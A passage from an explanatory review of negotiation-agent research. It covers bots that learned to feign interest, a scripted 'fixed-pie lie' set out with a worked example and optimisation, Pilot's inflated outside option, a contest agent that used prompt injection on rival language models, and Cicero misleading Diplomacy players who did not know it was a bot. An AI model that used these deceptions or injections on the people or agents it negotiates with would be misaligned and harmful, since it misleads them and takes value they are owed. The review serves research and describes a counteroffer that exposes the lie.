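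The selfish bot that trained against another selfish bot instead learned to concede to avoid an impasse, and its partners scored more than it did. Chawla and colleagues consider it the best of the six because it created the most value in total without significantly lowering its own score. It could still miss some value, however. In the sample conversation they print, the bot got 7 points and the person 10, but they missed another point because the person ended up with a hat that was worth 1 point to the bot and nothing to the person.

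The standard bot's result also suggests that the gaps between bots and people may not be stable. In 2017 the bot trained with reinforcement learning alone lost to people by 0.7 points, while in 2023 nearly the same bot beat them by 0.9. Chawla and colleagues trained theirs on about four times as many conversations and recruited people from a different website, and either change might explain the reversal. With a swing that large, the strongest Facebook bot's lead of 0.4 is weak evidence of an advantage. The 2023 study did not include pairs of people, so it is unclear whether any of its six bots reached the human baseline.

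Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021) tried a different way to improve the training partner in *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents*. They let the partner keep learning. Whenever the learning bot made an unfamiliar move, a stand-in expert showed the partner how to answer it, so the partner learned to reject repeated unfair demands. The researchers report that the resulting bots scored higher with people, and reached more Pareto optimal deals, than bots with standard training.

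Modern language models can develop the same stubbornness. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *IB-RL*, trained a model on the Facebook game against a single fixed partner, the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro. It reached a deal in 86.4% of talks with that partner and 88.4% with another model it had not trained against, but in only 46.2% with a copy of itself. Two models that trained together, each learning from its own score, reached deals in 98.4% and 92.7% of talks with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and in about 71% with copies of themselves. The experiment involved no people, but it suggests that testing a bot against easygoing partners can hide its stubbornness.

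### Later bots in the same game

Two of the Facebook researchers, Yarats and Lewis, soon reported scores above a human baseline in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (2017). Their bot first chose what kind of proposal to make and then put it into words. Reinforcement learning adjusted only the first step, which kept the English intact and cut the share of conversations with a repeated message to 1%, compared with 12% for a bot with the older training. In 1,415 conversations, people faced a bot or another person at random. Two bots with rollouts averaged 7.45 and 6.99 points, while people averaged 6.64.

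Yarats and Lewis do not give the agreement rates or the partners' scores, or say whether failed talks count. If 20% of the human pairs failed, as in the original data, an average of 6.64 over all talks would require 8.3 points per completed deal. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, calculate that two players can average at most 7.5 each in their version of the game. So either failures were rare in the new experiment or the averages exclude them. In the second case, the averages should be compared with the 8.0 that the strongest 2017 bot earned in completed deals, and they don't show that the new bots beat the baseline.

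Li and colleagues give clearer figures from their version without chat, in which they tested five agents against people. One agent, which had learned by playing against itself, outscored people by 6.50 to 5.86. People averaged 6.93 against each other, about a point more than they scored against this agent. The agent's own average was also below 6.93, although its margin of error includes that figure. The players exchanged only proposals, so the agent could not lie in words, but it could still ask for items that were worthless to it. The agent the researchers had selected for fairness scored 5.98, while its human partners averaged 7.39, more than people scored against each other.

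Liao and colleagues came closest to measuring whether this kind of training makes bots less honest. They started with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, and gave it no examples of human bargaining. The model negotiated with a copy of itself for ten rounds of 500 games, and after each round they retrained it on the conversations that had scored above average. Against people, its score rose from 0.8 to 4.9 and its agreement rate from 13.3% to 76.5%. The improvement came almost entirely from closing more deals. In games that ended in a deal, later versions of the model scored no better with people than earlier ones.

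They then had GPT-4, a stronger model, check the messages in the bots' games with each other for false statements about an item's value, offers of items that did not exist, and proposals that contradicted what the two sides had already agreed. The share of messages with such problems fell from 27% to 6%. Liao and colleagues contrast this with the work of Lewis and colleagues, which they say found that training increased lying. But Lewis and colleagues reported only that their bots had learned to deceive, and did not measure how often they did so.

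The starting points probably explain part of the difference. The Facebook bot already reached a deal with its own copy 88% of the time before reinforcement learning, so it could score higher mainly by getting better terms. GPT-3.5 initially reached a deal with its copy in 7% of games, so it could gain most by keeping its messages accurate enough for the two sides to record the same division. The check would also have missed the published example of feigned interest, because the Facebook bot asked for the books without stating what they were worth, and its offer was possible and contradicted nothing.

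A measure of the partner's beliefs, such as the belief misalignment that Abdulhai and colleagues proposed, could detect feigned interest. Their test settings included this game, with 3,372 conversations, 99.8% of which ended in agreement. Lewis and colleagues, however, do not report what people thought the bot wanted before and after it asked for the books.

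## Does lying about preferences work on people? Agents that use the fixed-pie assumption

Nobody designed the Facebook bots to feint, and Lewis and colleagues had no honest bot to compare them with. Researchers at the University of Southern California instead worked out which lie about preferences should gain the most against a typical person, scripted it, and compared it with honesty. They called it the fixed-pie lie because people who make the fixed-pie assumption are ready to believe it.

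### How the lie works

The agent first finds out what the person wants, then claims to want the same things in the same order. Finally, it proposes a split that would be equal if the claim were true, but actually gives the agent more than half of the gains.

Suppose a person and an agent are dividing four apples and four oranges. Each apple is worth 2 points to the person and each orange 1. The agent's values are the reverse, so the whole pool is worth 12 points to either of them. If both are honest, the person takes the apples, the agent takes the oranges, and each scores 8.

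If the agent claims to prefer apples too, the two sides seem to want the same things. It then seems that no trade can help both and that the fair solution is 6 points each. Three divisions appear to give each side 6 points, but they differ greatly in their real value to the agent.

| Agent takes | Person takes | Agent's score if its claim were true | Agent's real score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
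| 2 apples, 2 oranges | 2 apples, 2 oranges | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 apples | 1 apple, 4 oranges | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 apple, 4 oranges | 3 apples | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 oranges (the honest trade) | 4 apples | 4 | 8 | 8 |

The agent proposes to take one apple and all the oranges. The person thinks the split is even, but the agent gets 9 points and the person 6. Compared with the honest trade, the agent gains 1 point and the person loses 2, because the agent has taken an apple that the person values more. The deal is still Pareto optimal, since the agent would lose a point by giving the apple back and the person has nothing to offer for it. A researcher who checked only for missed trades would not notice anything wrong.

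The person's 6 points are also what they would have got by splitting every fruit evenly. Someone who never expected to find a trade does no worse than they expected, which may be why the lie causes so little resentment.

Gratch and colleagues express the liar's problem as an optimisation. Let aᵢ be the true value to the agent of one unit of item i, āᵢ the value it claims, and bᵢ the value to the person. The agent receives xᵢ units, the person receives yᵢ, and Lᵢ units are available. The agent chooses its claims to make its real score, Σ aᵢxᵢ, as large as possible, where the division x solves:

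maximise Σ āᵢxᵢ, subject to Σ āᵢxᵢ ≤ Σ bᵢyᵢ and xᵢ + yᵢ ≤ Lᵢ

The deal must look efficient, and the agent's apparent score must not exceed the person's. Gratch and colleagues assume that both sides only rank the items, so five items always have the values 1 to 5 in some order. They cite a proof by their colleague Nguyen that, if there are equally many units of every item, the best lie is to copy the other side's ranking. Copying makes every possible trade look pointless, so the agent can choose whichever of the equal-looking divisions suits it best.

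They also calculated the outcome for all 14,400 combinations of two rankings over five items. When items could be split freely, the lie beat honesty except when both sides really had the same ranking. Against the lie, the person always got 7.5 of a possible 15 points. If the rankings are exact opposites, honest trading gives each side 10.5 points, while the formula gives a lying agent 12.75. When items could not be split, the lie sometimes gained nothing, but it never lowered the agent's score.

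### Learning what to claim

These calculations assume that the agent already knows the person's ranking. Usually it has to ask, and people who answer questions about their priorities expect to learn something in return. The agent can meet this expectation with the fixed-pie lie. It asks whether the person likes apples better than oranges, and if the person says yes, it falsely replies that it does too.

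An agent that stops asking about a person's preferences too soon may guess their ranking wrong. Gratch and colleagues give an example with one pear, one banana and one apple, worth 3, 2 and 1 points to the agent. The person says they prefer the apple to the banana. If their full ranking is apple, banana, pear, the agent can claim the same ranking, offer the apple and keep the rest. The split looks like 3 points each, but the agent gets 5. If the person likes the pear best, however, the apple is worth only 2 to them and the other two pieces are worth 4, so they will see the offer as unfair.

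Lying too early can also hurt the agent. If it claims that apples are its favourite and then learns that the person likes them least, it must either accept apples it doesn't want or take back what it said.

Gratch and colleagues simulated this with two sides that ranked five items in opposite orders. The agent asked one to ten questions, then made a single offer to a truthful program, which accepted only if the offer looked fair. They compared an agent that told the fixed-pie lie, an honest agent, and an agent that tried to reveal as little useful information as possible. Both manipulative agents did better than the honest one when they asked few questions, and the fixed-pie agent did best when it asked enough to learn the whole ranking. For some numbers of questions in between, the honest agent earned more.

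### How people responded

The simulated partner accepted any offer that looked fair, but people may not. In the scripted fruit negotiation described earlier, participants also rated the offer and the other party on a five-point scale.

| Other party's statements | Accepted the offer | Fairness of the offer | Satisfaction | Trust in the other party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-pie lie | 88% | 3.73 | 3.73 | 3.15 |
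| Honest | 58% | 2.81 | 3.12 | 3.04 |
| No information | 56% | 3.04 | 3.26 | 3.19 |

The lie significantly raised acceptance and perceived fairness. The gains in satisfaction were not quite statistically significant, and trust hardly differed between the groups. Participants therefore gave no sign that they had noticed the lie.

Answering the person's questions was not enough to win acceptance, since the honest partner also answered them and did no better than the silent one. Gratch and colleagues argue that this is because honesty let people see that there was more to share and that the other side was keeping most of it.

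However, the honest condition is a demanding test of honesty, because the partner openly said what she wanted and then made a lopsided offer. An honest negotiator who hoped to reach a deal would more likely propose the equal trade, but the experiment did not include an honest partner who made that offer.

By a rough calculation, lying helps when it hides a large gain, but a few refusals are enough to cancel a small one. In Gratch and colleagues' fruit basket example, the liar gets $30, while an honest trade gives each side $20. If 88% of people accepted the liar's offer and failed talks were worth nothing, the liar would average $26.40, more than an honest partner would get even if everyone accepted the equal trade. In the example with four apples and four oranges, the liar gets 9 points instead of 8. At the same acceptance rate, the liar would average 7.9 points, slightly less than an honest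 partner whose offer everyone accepted.

Participants also had no money at stake. They judged a finished offer, and the experiment did not record what they thought the other party wanted. They may have believed the lie, or doubted it but found nothing in the conversation that justified refusing.

Nazari, Lucas and Gratch (2017), in *Fixed-pie Lie in Action*, tested the tactic in live negotiations. They used IAGO, a website where a person and an animated agent divide items by exchanging offers, statements about preferences and displays of emotion. The agent that used the fixed-pie lie won more points, and people still saw it as fair and honest. This is stronger evidence than the imagined dialogue provides, because participants could question the agent and propose their own deals.

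In a second study, Nazari and colleagues examined how far such agents could push for more. The agents still gained a lot in the short term, but they left people dissatisfied, and the researchers doubted that the approach would succeed over time. The theory suggests a reason. The lie makes an unequal deal look equal, but an agent that asks for more than half of the apparent total looks greedy anyway.

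The model also assumes that each side simply ranks the items and that the value of one item doesn't depend on the others. Nazari and Gratch were concerned that these restrictions might make the model useless in real settings, so in *Predictive Models of Malicious Behavior in Human Negotiations* they compared it with a large collection of face-to-face negotiations between people, and they report support for it. The comparison is evidence on whether the model describes how people deceive each other, but it can't show how people respond to a machine that does the same.

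The agents in these experiments lied because researchers had scripted them to. A language model might choose to lie without a script, or make offers that are inconsistent with its lie. *When Agents Lie* (2026) studies deception among language models that announce their moves in repeated games. When the models departed from their announcements, they had usually planned to do so in their private reasoning. This was true in over 90% of cases under the conditions with the most deception. The same model could always follow its announcements in one game and depart from them almost every time in another.

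Some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as empty talk, and the resulting payoff gaps lasted through all ten rounds. The fixed-pie lie depends on the same kind of mismatch, because it works only if the listener takes a statement about preferences seriously. The listeners in those games were other models, though, so the results don't show how often people would believe a language model that claimed to want the same things they did.

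### A counteroffer that exposes the lie

Gratch and colleagues suggest a simple defence: offer the other side the same deal in reverse. In the example with four apples and four oranges, the person could reply, "You take the three apples, and I'll take one apple and the oranges." If the agent's claim were true, both versions would be worth 6 points to it, so it should be willing to take either. In fact, accepting the reversed deal would cut the agent's score from 9 to 3, while the person would still get 6. Refusing it would contradict what the agent said about its preferences.

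A person loses nothing by using this defence, but they have to suspect a lie first, and the lie works by giving them no reason to. Gratch and colleagues hope to teach such tactics by letting students practise against deceptive agents. They also expect liars to adapt. For example, if a person asks directly whether the agent prefers apples to oranges, the agent can dodge by saying that it likes bananas better than pears. A company whose agent tells different lies to different customers also risks being caught if those customers talk to each other.

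### When people deceive the agent

People can also lie to agents, and their willingness to do so depends on the tactic and on their experience. In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) developed a questionnaire in which people rate 17 negotiation tactics from 1 (would never authorise) to 7 (would certainly authorise). Across three studies, the average rating was about 5 for withholding information and for tough bargaining, but only 3.5 to 3.8 for misrepresentation. Many people who would hide their priorities were reluctant to state false ones. Professional rules can be more permissive. Gratch and colleagues note that the American Bar Association's code forbids lawyers to knowingly misrepresent facts, but does not count statements about price or value in a negotiation as facts.

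Mell and colleagues combined the ratings for misrepresentation, withholding and displays of negative emotion into one deception score. They first asked 741 people to imagine an important negotiation, such as buying a car or a house, and either negotiating themselves or programming an agent to do it. People who imagined using an agent endorsed deception slightly more (4.17 versus 3.86). More experienced negotiators also endorsed it more, but mainly when they imagined negotiating themselves. A study of 173 people found a difference between the two groups in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

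These results conflict with earlier work by de Melo and colleagues, who found that people treated others more fairly when they programmed an agent to act for them. De Melo's participants had to specify a response to every possible offer, whereas Mell's approved general tactics. Mell and colleagues suggest that working through every offer may make people think more about fairness, and that a general tactic may be easier to excuse.

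In the third study, 190 people each negotiated with an agent on IAGO for ten minutes over 20 items. Half of the agent designs were tough, opening with a demand for nearly everything and conceding slowly, and half made fair offers throughout. Within each group, one agent was polite and one was rude. No agent lied, and all answered questions about their preferences. Participants completed the questionnaire before and after negotiating.

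The tough agents averaged 36.6 points to their partners' 24.7, while the fair agents averaged 32.0 to their partners' 30.0. The combined totals were almost the same, so toughness mostly moved points from the person to the agent. An agent can therefore take a much larger share without lying about its preferences. Whether the agent was polite or rude made no significant difference. These agents ran less risk of ending without a deal than the Facebook bots, because they all made a last-minute offer that slightly favoured the person if time was running out.

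Mell, Lucas and Gratch first reported this experiment in *Welcome to the Real World* (2018), which emphasised its effect on people's own ethics. People's endorsement of misrepresentation rose from 3.63 to 4.09 after they faced a tough agent and fell from 3.96 to 3.84 after they faced a fair one. People became more willing to lie to others after meeting an agent that had not lied to them, so the researchers suggest that people retaliate against hard bargaining without caring whether they use the same tactic. The effect remained when the researchers controlled for the points people had earned, which counts against the explanation that people were simply angry at losing.

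The shift is real but modest, and the clearest finding is that people who faced tough agents and people who faced fair agents moved in different directions. On the combined deception score, those who faced tough agents rose from 4.10 to 4.32, which was not statistically significant by itself. Those who faced fair agents fell from 4.30 to 3.99, which was significant. The tough agents' partners started out less willing to deceive, so some of the movement may be chance differences evening out.

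The questionnaire measures what people say they would allow an agent to do, and they may behave differently when they do the lying themselves. Jahan and Mell (2024), in *Unraveling the Tapestry of Deception and Personality*, used a version of IAGO that records lies directly, counting one whenever a participant states false preferences or claims an alternative deal that doesn't exist. Participants' own reports of how truthful they had been largely matched the record.

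In a later experiment, *Decoding Negotiation Dynamics* (Jahan and Mell, 2025), 82 people negotiated with a scripted opponent presented as either a human or an AI. Participants could choose whether to let the opponent see their facial expressions through a webcam, although the system never sent them. Of those who refused, 39.3% lied, compared with 16.7% of those who agreed. That works out to 20 of the 82 participants, or about a quarter. People lied at similar rates whether they were told the opponent was a human or an AI, though a sample this small could miss a moderate difference.

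Participants who lied scored about 4 points more than those who didn't, after allowing for the webcam choice. Participants who hid their faces averaged 25.5 points, compared with 20.9 for those who showed them. Participants chose whether to lie and whether to share their video, so lying may not have caused the higher scores. Some may have refused the webcam because they already planned to deceive, and more determined negotiators may both lie more and bargain harder. Lying could plausibly have helped, though, because the fair agents in Mell and colleagues' experiment used people's stated preferences to construct their offers. An agent that does this without checking those preferences can itself be deceived by the fixed-pie lie.

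## Do agents outscore people in competitions?

The agent that used the fixed-pie lie also competed in a public contest in 2017 and finished first on points. Such contests have tested far more bargaining strategies on people than any single experiment could. But they mostly compare the entries with one another and seldom show what a person in the agent's place would have earned. Several older laboratory studies did compare agents with people in the same role, with mixed results.

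### Early agents in the laboratory

*Can Automated Agents Proficiently Negotiate With Humans?* (Lin and Kraus, 2010) reviews agents that were tested against people. It leaves out agents tested only against other programs, because people do not reliably choose the move with the highest expected payoff, and a program that assumes they do can go wrong. Almost all the agents exchanged structured offers and could not read free text. The review describes the results without giving scores, so the table shows who did better but not by how much.

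| Agent | Task | How it modelled people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutONA | Trading goods by price and quantity | Estimated each trader's likely price from earlier deals | First version did worse than people; a retuned one did about as well |
| Cliff-Edge | Single offers, such as splitting a sum | Learned from earlier opponents' answers | Higher average payoff than people |
| Colored Trails agent (Ficici and Pfeffer) | Trading coloured chips | Learned models of human reasoning from games between people | About as well as people |
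| Colored Trails agent (Gal and colleagues) | Proposing one trade of chips | Predicted whether a person would accept each offer | Better than people |
| Guessing Heuristic | A sale with several terms | Inferred preferences from the pattern of offers | Depended on the pairing |
| QOAgent | Several issues under a deadline | Updated its guess about the opponent's type | More agreements and higher scores than people |

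The Cliff-Edge agent played games such as the ultimatum game, in which one side proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. The agent met a new person each time and used each answer to judge other offers too. If someone accepted 40 out of 100, it also counted 45 and 50 as accepted, and if someone rejected 20, it also counted 15 and 10 as rejected. It offered more after a rejection and less after an acceptance, which moved it towards the lowest offer that people would usually accept.

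The QOAgent kept a short list of opponent types, each with its own preferences. After every offer or reply, it updated the probability of each type with Bayes' rule:

P(type | offer) = P(offer | type) × P(type) / P(offer)

An agent might start by assigning a 50% probability to a job candidate caring about long-term prospects and 50% to the candidate caring about the immediate terms. If the candidate then makes an offer that the first type would make 60% of the time and the second 20%, the probability of the first type rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%, and the agent can adjust its next offer to match.

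Of the early results, the QOAgent's are the hardest to reconcile with the weak-bargainer explanation. The agent outscored its human counterparts, and the two sides' combined score was also higher than when two people negotiated. At least part of its lead therefore came from better deals or fewer failed negotiations, rather than from taking its partner's share. However, it needed a ready-made list of opponent types, and it could do worse when there were many possible offers.

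Whether the Guessing Heuristic agent outscored people depended on the comparison. When its developers compared talks between two agents with talks between two people, the agent buyers usually did better than the human buyers. But when people played the buyer against an agent seller, they did somewhat better than the agent buyers had. The developers attributed this to people forcing the agent to concede more than they did themselves.

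None of these agents followed the equilibrium strategy, which game theory prescribes for two perfectly rational players. In some earlier experiments, an agent that did follow it kept repeating the same offer, and frustrated partners often left without a deal. People later walked away from the Facebook bots too, though for a different reason. AutONA's developers, by contrast, found it not aggressive enough. Lin and Kraus looked for a design feature that could explain the successful agents' results and found none.

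### The Human-Agent League

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) began in 2010 as a yearly contest between agents and added a Human-Agent League in 2017. In the league, people negotiate with the agents through IAGO, the website that Nazari and colleagues also used, where they build offers by clicking, choose messages from a fixed list and send emojis. An offer can cover only some of the items, and the two sides don't have to take turns.

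The menus spare contestants from writing software that understands free text. But *Towards Emotion-Aware Agents For Negotiation Dialogues* (Chawla, Clever and colleagues, 2021) points out that menus leave little room for persuasion and reduce emotion to emoticons and stock sentences. A strategy that wins on IAGO might do worse against someone free to argue.

In the first league, Mell and colleagues tested five entries and a baseline agent called Pinocchio, each on 25 American Mechanical Turk workers. Each person had one ten-minute negotiation over four issues, with three, two, six and three items. Both sides gained most from the six-item issue, but they valued the two three-item issues differently, so they could both gain by trading concessions. Each side would get a few points if they reached no deal. The organisers paid every worker a fixed amount and gave out lottery tickets for $10 credits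 according to points won.

The baseline agent, Pinocchio, asked people what they wanted and then made fair offers, a little at a time. LyingAgent, the fixed-pie liar, averaged 9.64 points more than Pinocchio, and Cena, the aggressive agent, averaged 6.86 more. Pinocchio averaged about 24 points per negotiation in the second league, which used the same task structure. If it scored about the same in 2017, LyingAgent earned roughly 40% more than Pinocchio and Cena roughly 28% more.

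Mell and colleagues do not report the people's average points, but they say LyingAgent's deals were close to a 70/30 split, which would give the person about three points for every seven the agent took. This wide gap does not show that people did worse than they would have against another person, because no two people negotiated this task with each other.

The transcripts support one prediction of the fixed-pie theory, that the liar has to learn a person's priorities before it can lie well. LyingAgent scored higher when people had told it more about their preferences. Making many offers lowered its score, but less when it had this information. Most contestants' agents collected such information but used it poorly. The other entries did not score higher when people told them more about their preferences, and Elphaba scored lower.

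People liked Pinocchio best. After the talks, they rated on seven-point scales how satisfied they were, how much they liked the agent and whether they would deal with it again. Wotan, the best-liked entry, scored 1.18 points below Pinocchio, though the gap was not quite statistically significant. Wotan made high opening demands but conceded faster than Cena and kept a neutral tone. People liked Wotan more when it sent more messages, while Cena's aggressive messages made people like it less.

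### Three rounds with the same person

In 2018 the organisers dropped the prize for being liked. They reasoned that if an agent loses points in later rounds because people dislike it, its total score will reflect that. Each person now had three seven-minute negotiations with the same agent, and ten entries and the baseline each faced about 25 people.

Mell and colleagues report an average total of 76.96 points for the agents and 72.82 for Pinocchio. The winner, Equalist, was the agent that did people a favour and then had it repaid. It averaged 89.72, significantly more than the next-best agent. In the first round, when it did the favour, it scored 24.5, almost level with the average agent's 24.8. It scored 36.1 in the second round, against an average of 26.7, and about 29 in the third, against 25.9. So doing the favour barely lowered Equalist's score relative to its rivals, but people gave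 up a lot of points to repay it.

Equalist also had the largest lead over its own partners, but the organisers again do not give the partners' points, so the lead could have been, for example, 10 points or 40.

The second league also complicated the trade-off between winning and being liked. People liked an agent more when the two sides had created more value together, and winning made an agent less liked only when they had found that extra value. Otherwise, an agent could finish well ahead without being liked less. Mell and colleagues suggest that people who miss the trades that create value may not realise how badly they are doing, or that people may mind an unequal split more when they have helped to create the gains the agent takes.

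Under the first explanation, people didn't see that a better deal was available, which is also what protected LyingAgent in 2017. Equalist seems to have benefited from this without lying, by settling for lopsided deals within each round and trading favours between rounds. This weakens the hope that repeated dealings will discipline an agent, because a person who never sees the better deal has no reason to punish the agent for withholding it.

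Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and Main Results of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2019*, report that two agents, Dona and Draft, stood out from the rest in the third league. Dona changed the interface so that people had to answer its questions with the emoji buttons. Draft required people to describe their preferences in a set order before anything else could happen. People mostly went along with both. Neither tactic involves a false statement or a high demand, so neither deception nor toughness explains the agents' success. Both tactics gave the agents control over the order in which information came out. For the following year, the organisers decided to fix the rules of the interface in advance.

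### Pilot, the 2020 winner

Chawla and Lucas (2020), in *Pilot*, describe the agent that won the next contest, in which each agent again negotiated with the same person for three rounds. It combines tactics from several of its predecessors.

Pilot presses the person to say what they like before it will discuss offers. In earlier leagues, people on IAGO had seldom lied about their preferences and had made few offers, so asking was the best source of information. Once it has a rough ranking, Pilot opens with an offer that favours itself but doesn't demand everything, because the person is more likely to accept such an offer. It then gives up the items it wants least, one by one. Like Wotan, it proposes only complete divisions of the items, to save time. It presents itself as an experienced guide, with phrases such as "Let me help you out."

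Pilot uses the favour differently from Equalist. It first reminds the person that their joint decisions determine what both will earn, hoping to put them in a cooperative mood. It asks for the favour only after it knows some of the person's preferences, so that if they agree, it can make a full offer that greatly benefits itself. That year's baseline agent asked too early and claimed only one valuable item. To repay the favour, Pilot starts from a reasonable division and concedes three more items. In the last round, it shows anger each time the person rejects an offer, since this can no longer harm later rounds.

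Chawla and Lucas programmed Pilot to answer truthfully when asked about its preferences, though it volunteers nothing, and to lie about its outside option. If the person asks about that option, Pilot gives a figure 1.5 times the true one. If an impasse is worth 10 points to Pilot, for example, it claims 15. A person who believes this will think Pilot would reject any deal that gives it 12, although Pilot would gain by accepting. The lie hides the part of the zone of possible agreement that is best for the person. A check for false statements about preferences would not detect it.

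Chawla and Lucas give no scores, so it's unclear how much any of these tactics contributed, or whether the inflated figure mattered, since many people may never have asked about it. Pilot's reliance on people's honesty could also be a weakness, since about a quarter of participants in Jahan and Mell's later experiment lied.

### The MIT competition

In February 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a contest in which Vaccaro and colleagues asked people to write instructions for a negotiating agent. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They mainly negotiated with one another, over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The first version of the paper reports about 120,000 negotiations. Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, an MIT article on the version later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy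 of Sciences*, reports more than 180,000.

People bargained with the contestants' agents in a separate part of the contest, and 259 of them had completed 1,550 negotiations when Vaccaro and colleagues first reported. Vaccaro and colleagues do not report whether the people or the agents earned more, and Walsh's article gives no earnings for people either. They say they were still collecting data because they needed at least 100 negotiations per agent for a reliable ranking. With around 200 agents, 1,550 negotiations come to about eight each, which is too few to rank the agents but should be plenty to compare the average earnings of people and agents.

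The only published result from the human part is that people's reports of subjective value, which measures feelings about the negotiation, correlated with agents' reports (r = 0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues take this as a sign that warm agents would leave people more satisfied too. The correlation doesn't show whether warm agents would reach more deals with people, or on what terms.

Among the agents, warmth helped by preventing impasses. The researchers had GPT-4.5, another OpenAI model, rate each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and, separately, for dominance. Warm agents reached significantly more deals, which in the multi-issue tasks more than made up for their smaller gains per deal. Dominant agents were neither more nor less likely to reach a deal. They earned more per deal, but the two sides together created somewhat less value. Walsh writes that aggressive agents ran into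 more impasses. If the first version is right about dominance, the cause was probably their coldness rather than their assertiveness.

An agent could have both qualities, and the overall winner nearly did. Its instructions were to prepare before speaking by working out its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities. Human negotiators know this advice too, but an agent can follow it every time. The winner reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations, claimed more value than 93% of the other agents and ranked in the 97th percentile for how satisfied its counterparts were.

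The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, which means hiding commands in an ordinary message so that another language model obeys them, to make its opponents reveal their positions. When an opponent then offered less than it had revealed, the agent asked, "how am I supposed to do that?" Its counterparts' satisfaction ranked in the bottom 4%. Walsh notes that people would probably recognise the injected request as improper. The agent's top ranking largely reflects the weaknesses of GPT-4o-mini and is little evidence of how it would do with a human buyer.

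Researchers have long disagreed about whether programs can stand in for people in such tests. Lin and Kraus held that matching an agent with other programs is not enough, even when people wrote those programs to imitate human limits. Yet Lin et al. (2010), a separate paper from the same year, found that agents written by ordinary people can make it easier to evaluate a negotiator. Both positions can hold if programs are a cheap first screen and people are the final test. The choice of screen still matters. For example, according to ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League*, its current contest between agents rewards entries for misleading their opponents as well as for the deals they get. A trick that works on a rival's preference-guessing software may not work on a person.

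### Ranking the people instead

In August 2025 the Human-Agent League reversed the arrangement, offering a $1,000 prize pool to the people who did best against its agents. The players were attending an AI conference in Montreal and exchanged offers with an agent for up to five minutes. ANAC's *HAN 2025 Pilot* (2025) lists 27 people and 1,452 negotiations in three kinds of scenario.

| Scenario | Negotiations | People's average score (best possible about 100) | Talks ending in a deal |
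|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 446 | 36.5 | 49% |
| Island | 477 | 30.9 | 47% |
| Grocery | 529 | 29.8 | 40% |

People averaged about 32 points across all the negotiations, while the two winners finished with 95.6 and 95.4. The scoring rules explain much of the difference, because the organisers counted only each person's three best results in each kind of scenario. The winners negotiated 177 and 203 times, but only nine of those attempts counted towards each winner's final score. Some players also met the same scenarios again after their first hundred negotiations and could reuse what had worked.

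Under these rules, players lost almost nothing by failing to reach a deal. They could walk away from a negotiation they disliked and start another, so the low agreement rates do not show what people would do if a failed deal left them worse off. The near-perfect scores are more informative. They suggest that a persistent person can find an agent's weaknesses and exploit them repeatedly, as the weak-bargainer reading predicts, although anyone who tries 200 times will also have some lucky results. The organisers published no scores for the agents, so even in this contest the gap between people's and agents' scores is unknown.

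The first full edition of the new format ended in August 2026. Agents now send free text with their offers, which removes the restriction that Chawla, Clever and colleagues criticised. According to ANAC's *Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026), the organisers gave separate awards for individual advantage and subjective evaluation. The league also rewarded two goals separately in 2017.

### What a ranking can establish

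A contest compares strategies fairly, because every entry faces the same task and people from the same pool. It also brings out tactics that the organisers would not have thought to test, such as Dona's takeover of the interface. But if the entries are poor, the winning agent may still do worse than an ordinary person would, so Equalist's lead over Pinocchio does not show that it would do as well as a person.

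The second league drew on about 240 people. Another 50, bargaining in 25 pairs, would have provided a human baseline as precise as the score of any entry. Qian and colleagues included such a group in their study of a chip-trading game. Specially built statistical agents gained more than either the people or the language models, and made aggressive proposals that the other players often refused. Without the human group, the results would have shown that the statistical agents gained more than the language models, but not that they also did better than people.

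Rankings are also not very reliable when each score rests on 25 people. The best of ten entries has usually benefited from luck as well as skill, so its score tends to overstate how well it would do with new partners. In the first league, the gap between LyingAgent and Cena was not statistically significant, and the organisers gave first prize to the agent with the higher average. Equalist's larger lead is more reliable, though nobody has reported testing the same agent on a second group.

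Finally, a contest gives each entry a single score, which doesn't show how much each tactic contributed. Pilot asked questions first, traded favours, exaggerated its outside option and expressed anger at the end. To measure how the exaggeration affected its score, someone would have to run Pilot again with a truthful answer about its outside option and everything else unchanged.

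## Did Cicero beat people at Diplomacy by deceiving them?

Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, beat people by a wide margin at *Diplomacy*, a board game that rewards negotiation. Outside researchers have since measured the effects of its messages and its moves separately, and their results suggest that it won mostly because of its moves. Cicero did mislead people, but none of these studies measured how many points it gained by doing so.

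### The game and the result

In *Diplomacy*, seven players each control a European power before the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres on a map. Each turn, they talk privately in pairs, then all submit their moves at the same time. Equally supported sides usually block each other, so a player who wants to advance needs help from another player's units. Players can promise that help, agree a truce or plan a joint attack, but the rules don't make them keep their word.

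In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report on 40 games that Cicero played against 82 people in an online league between August and October 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn. Cicero averaged 25.8% of the score, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

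Each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of the number of centres they held. If one player ends with 10 centres and the others with 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0, the leader holds 29% of the centres but gets 100/238, or 42%, of the score. The shares always add up to 100%, so the average in a game between seven people is always 14.3%. Cicero scored 1.8 times that, and its opponents averaged about two percentage points less than they would have in a game without it.

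Cicero's opponents were not told that they were playing a program. The supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) explains that in earlier experiments without messaging, some players had tried to identify the bot so they could attack it. No messages during the games showed that anyone had recognised Cicero as a machine, though one player voiced a suspicion in a chat after a game.

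### How Cicero chose its moves and its words

Cicero had a planner, which chose moves, and a language model, which wrote messages about them. The planner began by predicting what everyone else would do. A model trained on human games estimated how likely a person was to make each move, given the board and the conversation so far. The planner then raised the probability of moves that would benefit the player:

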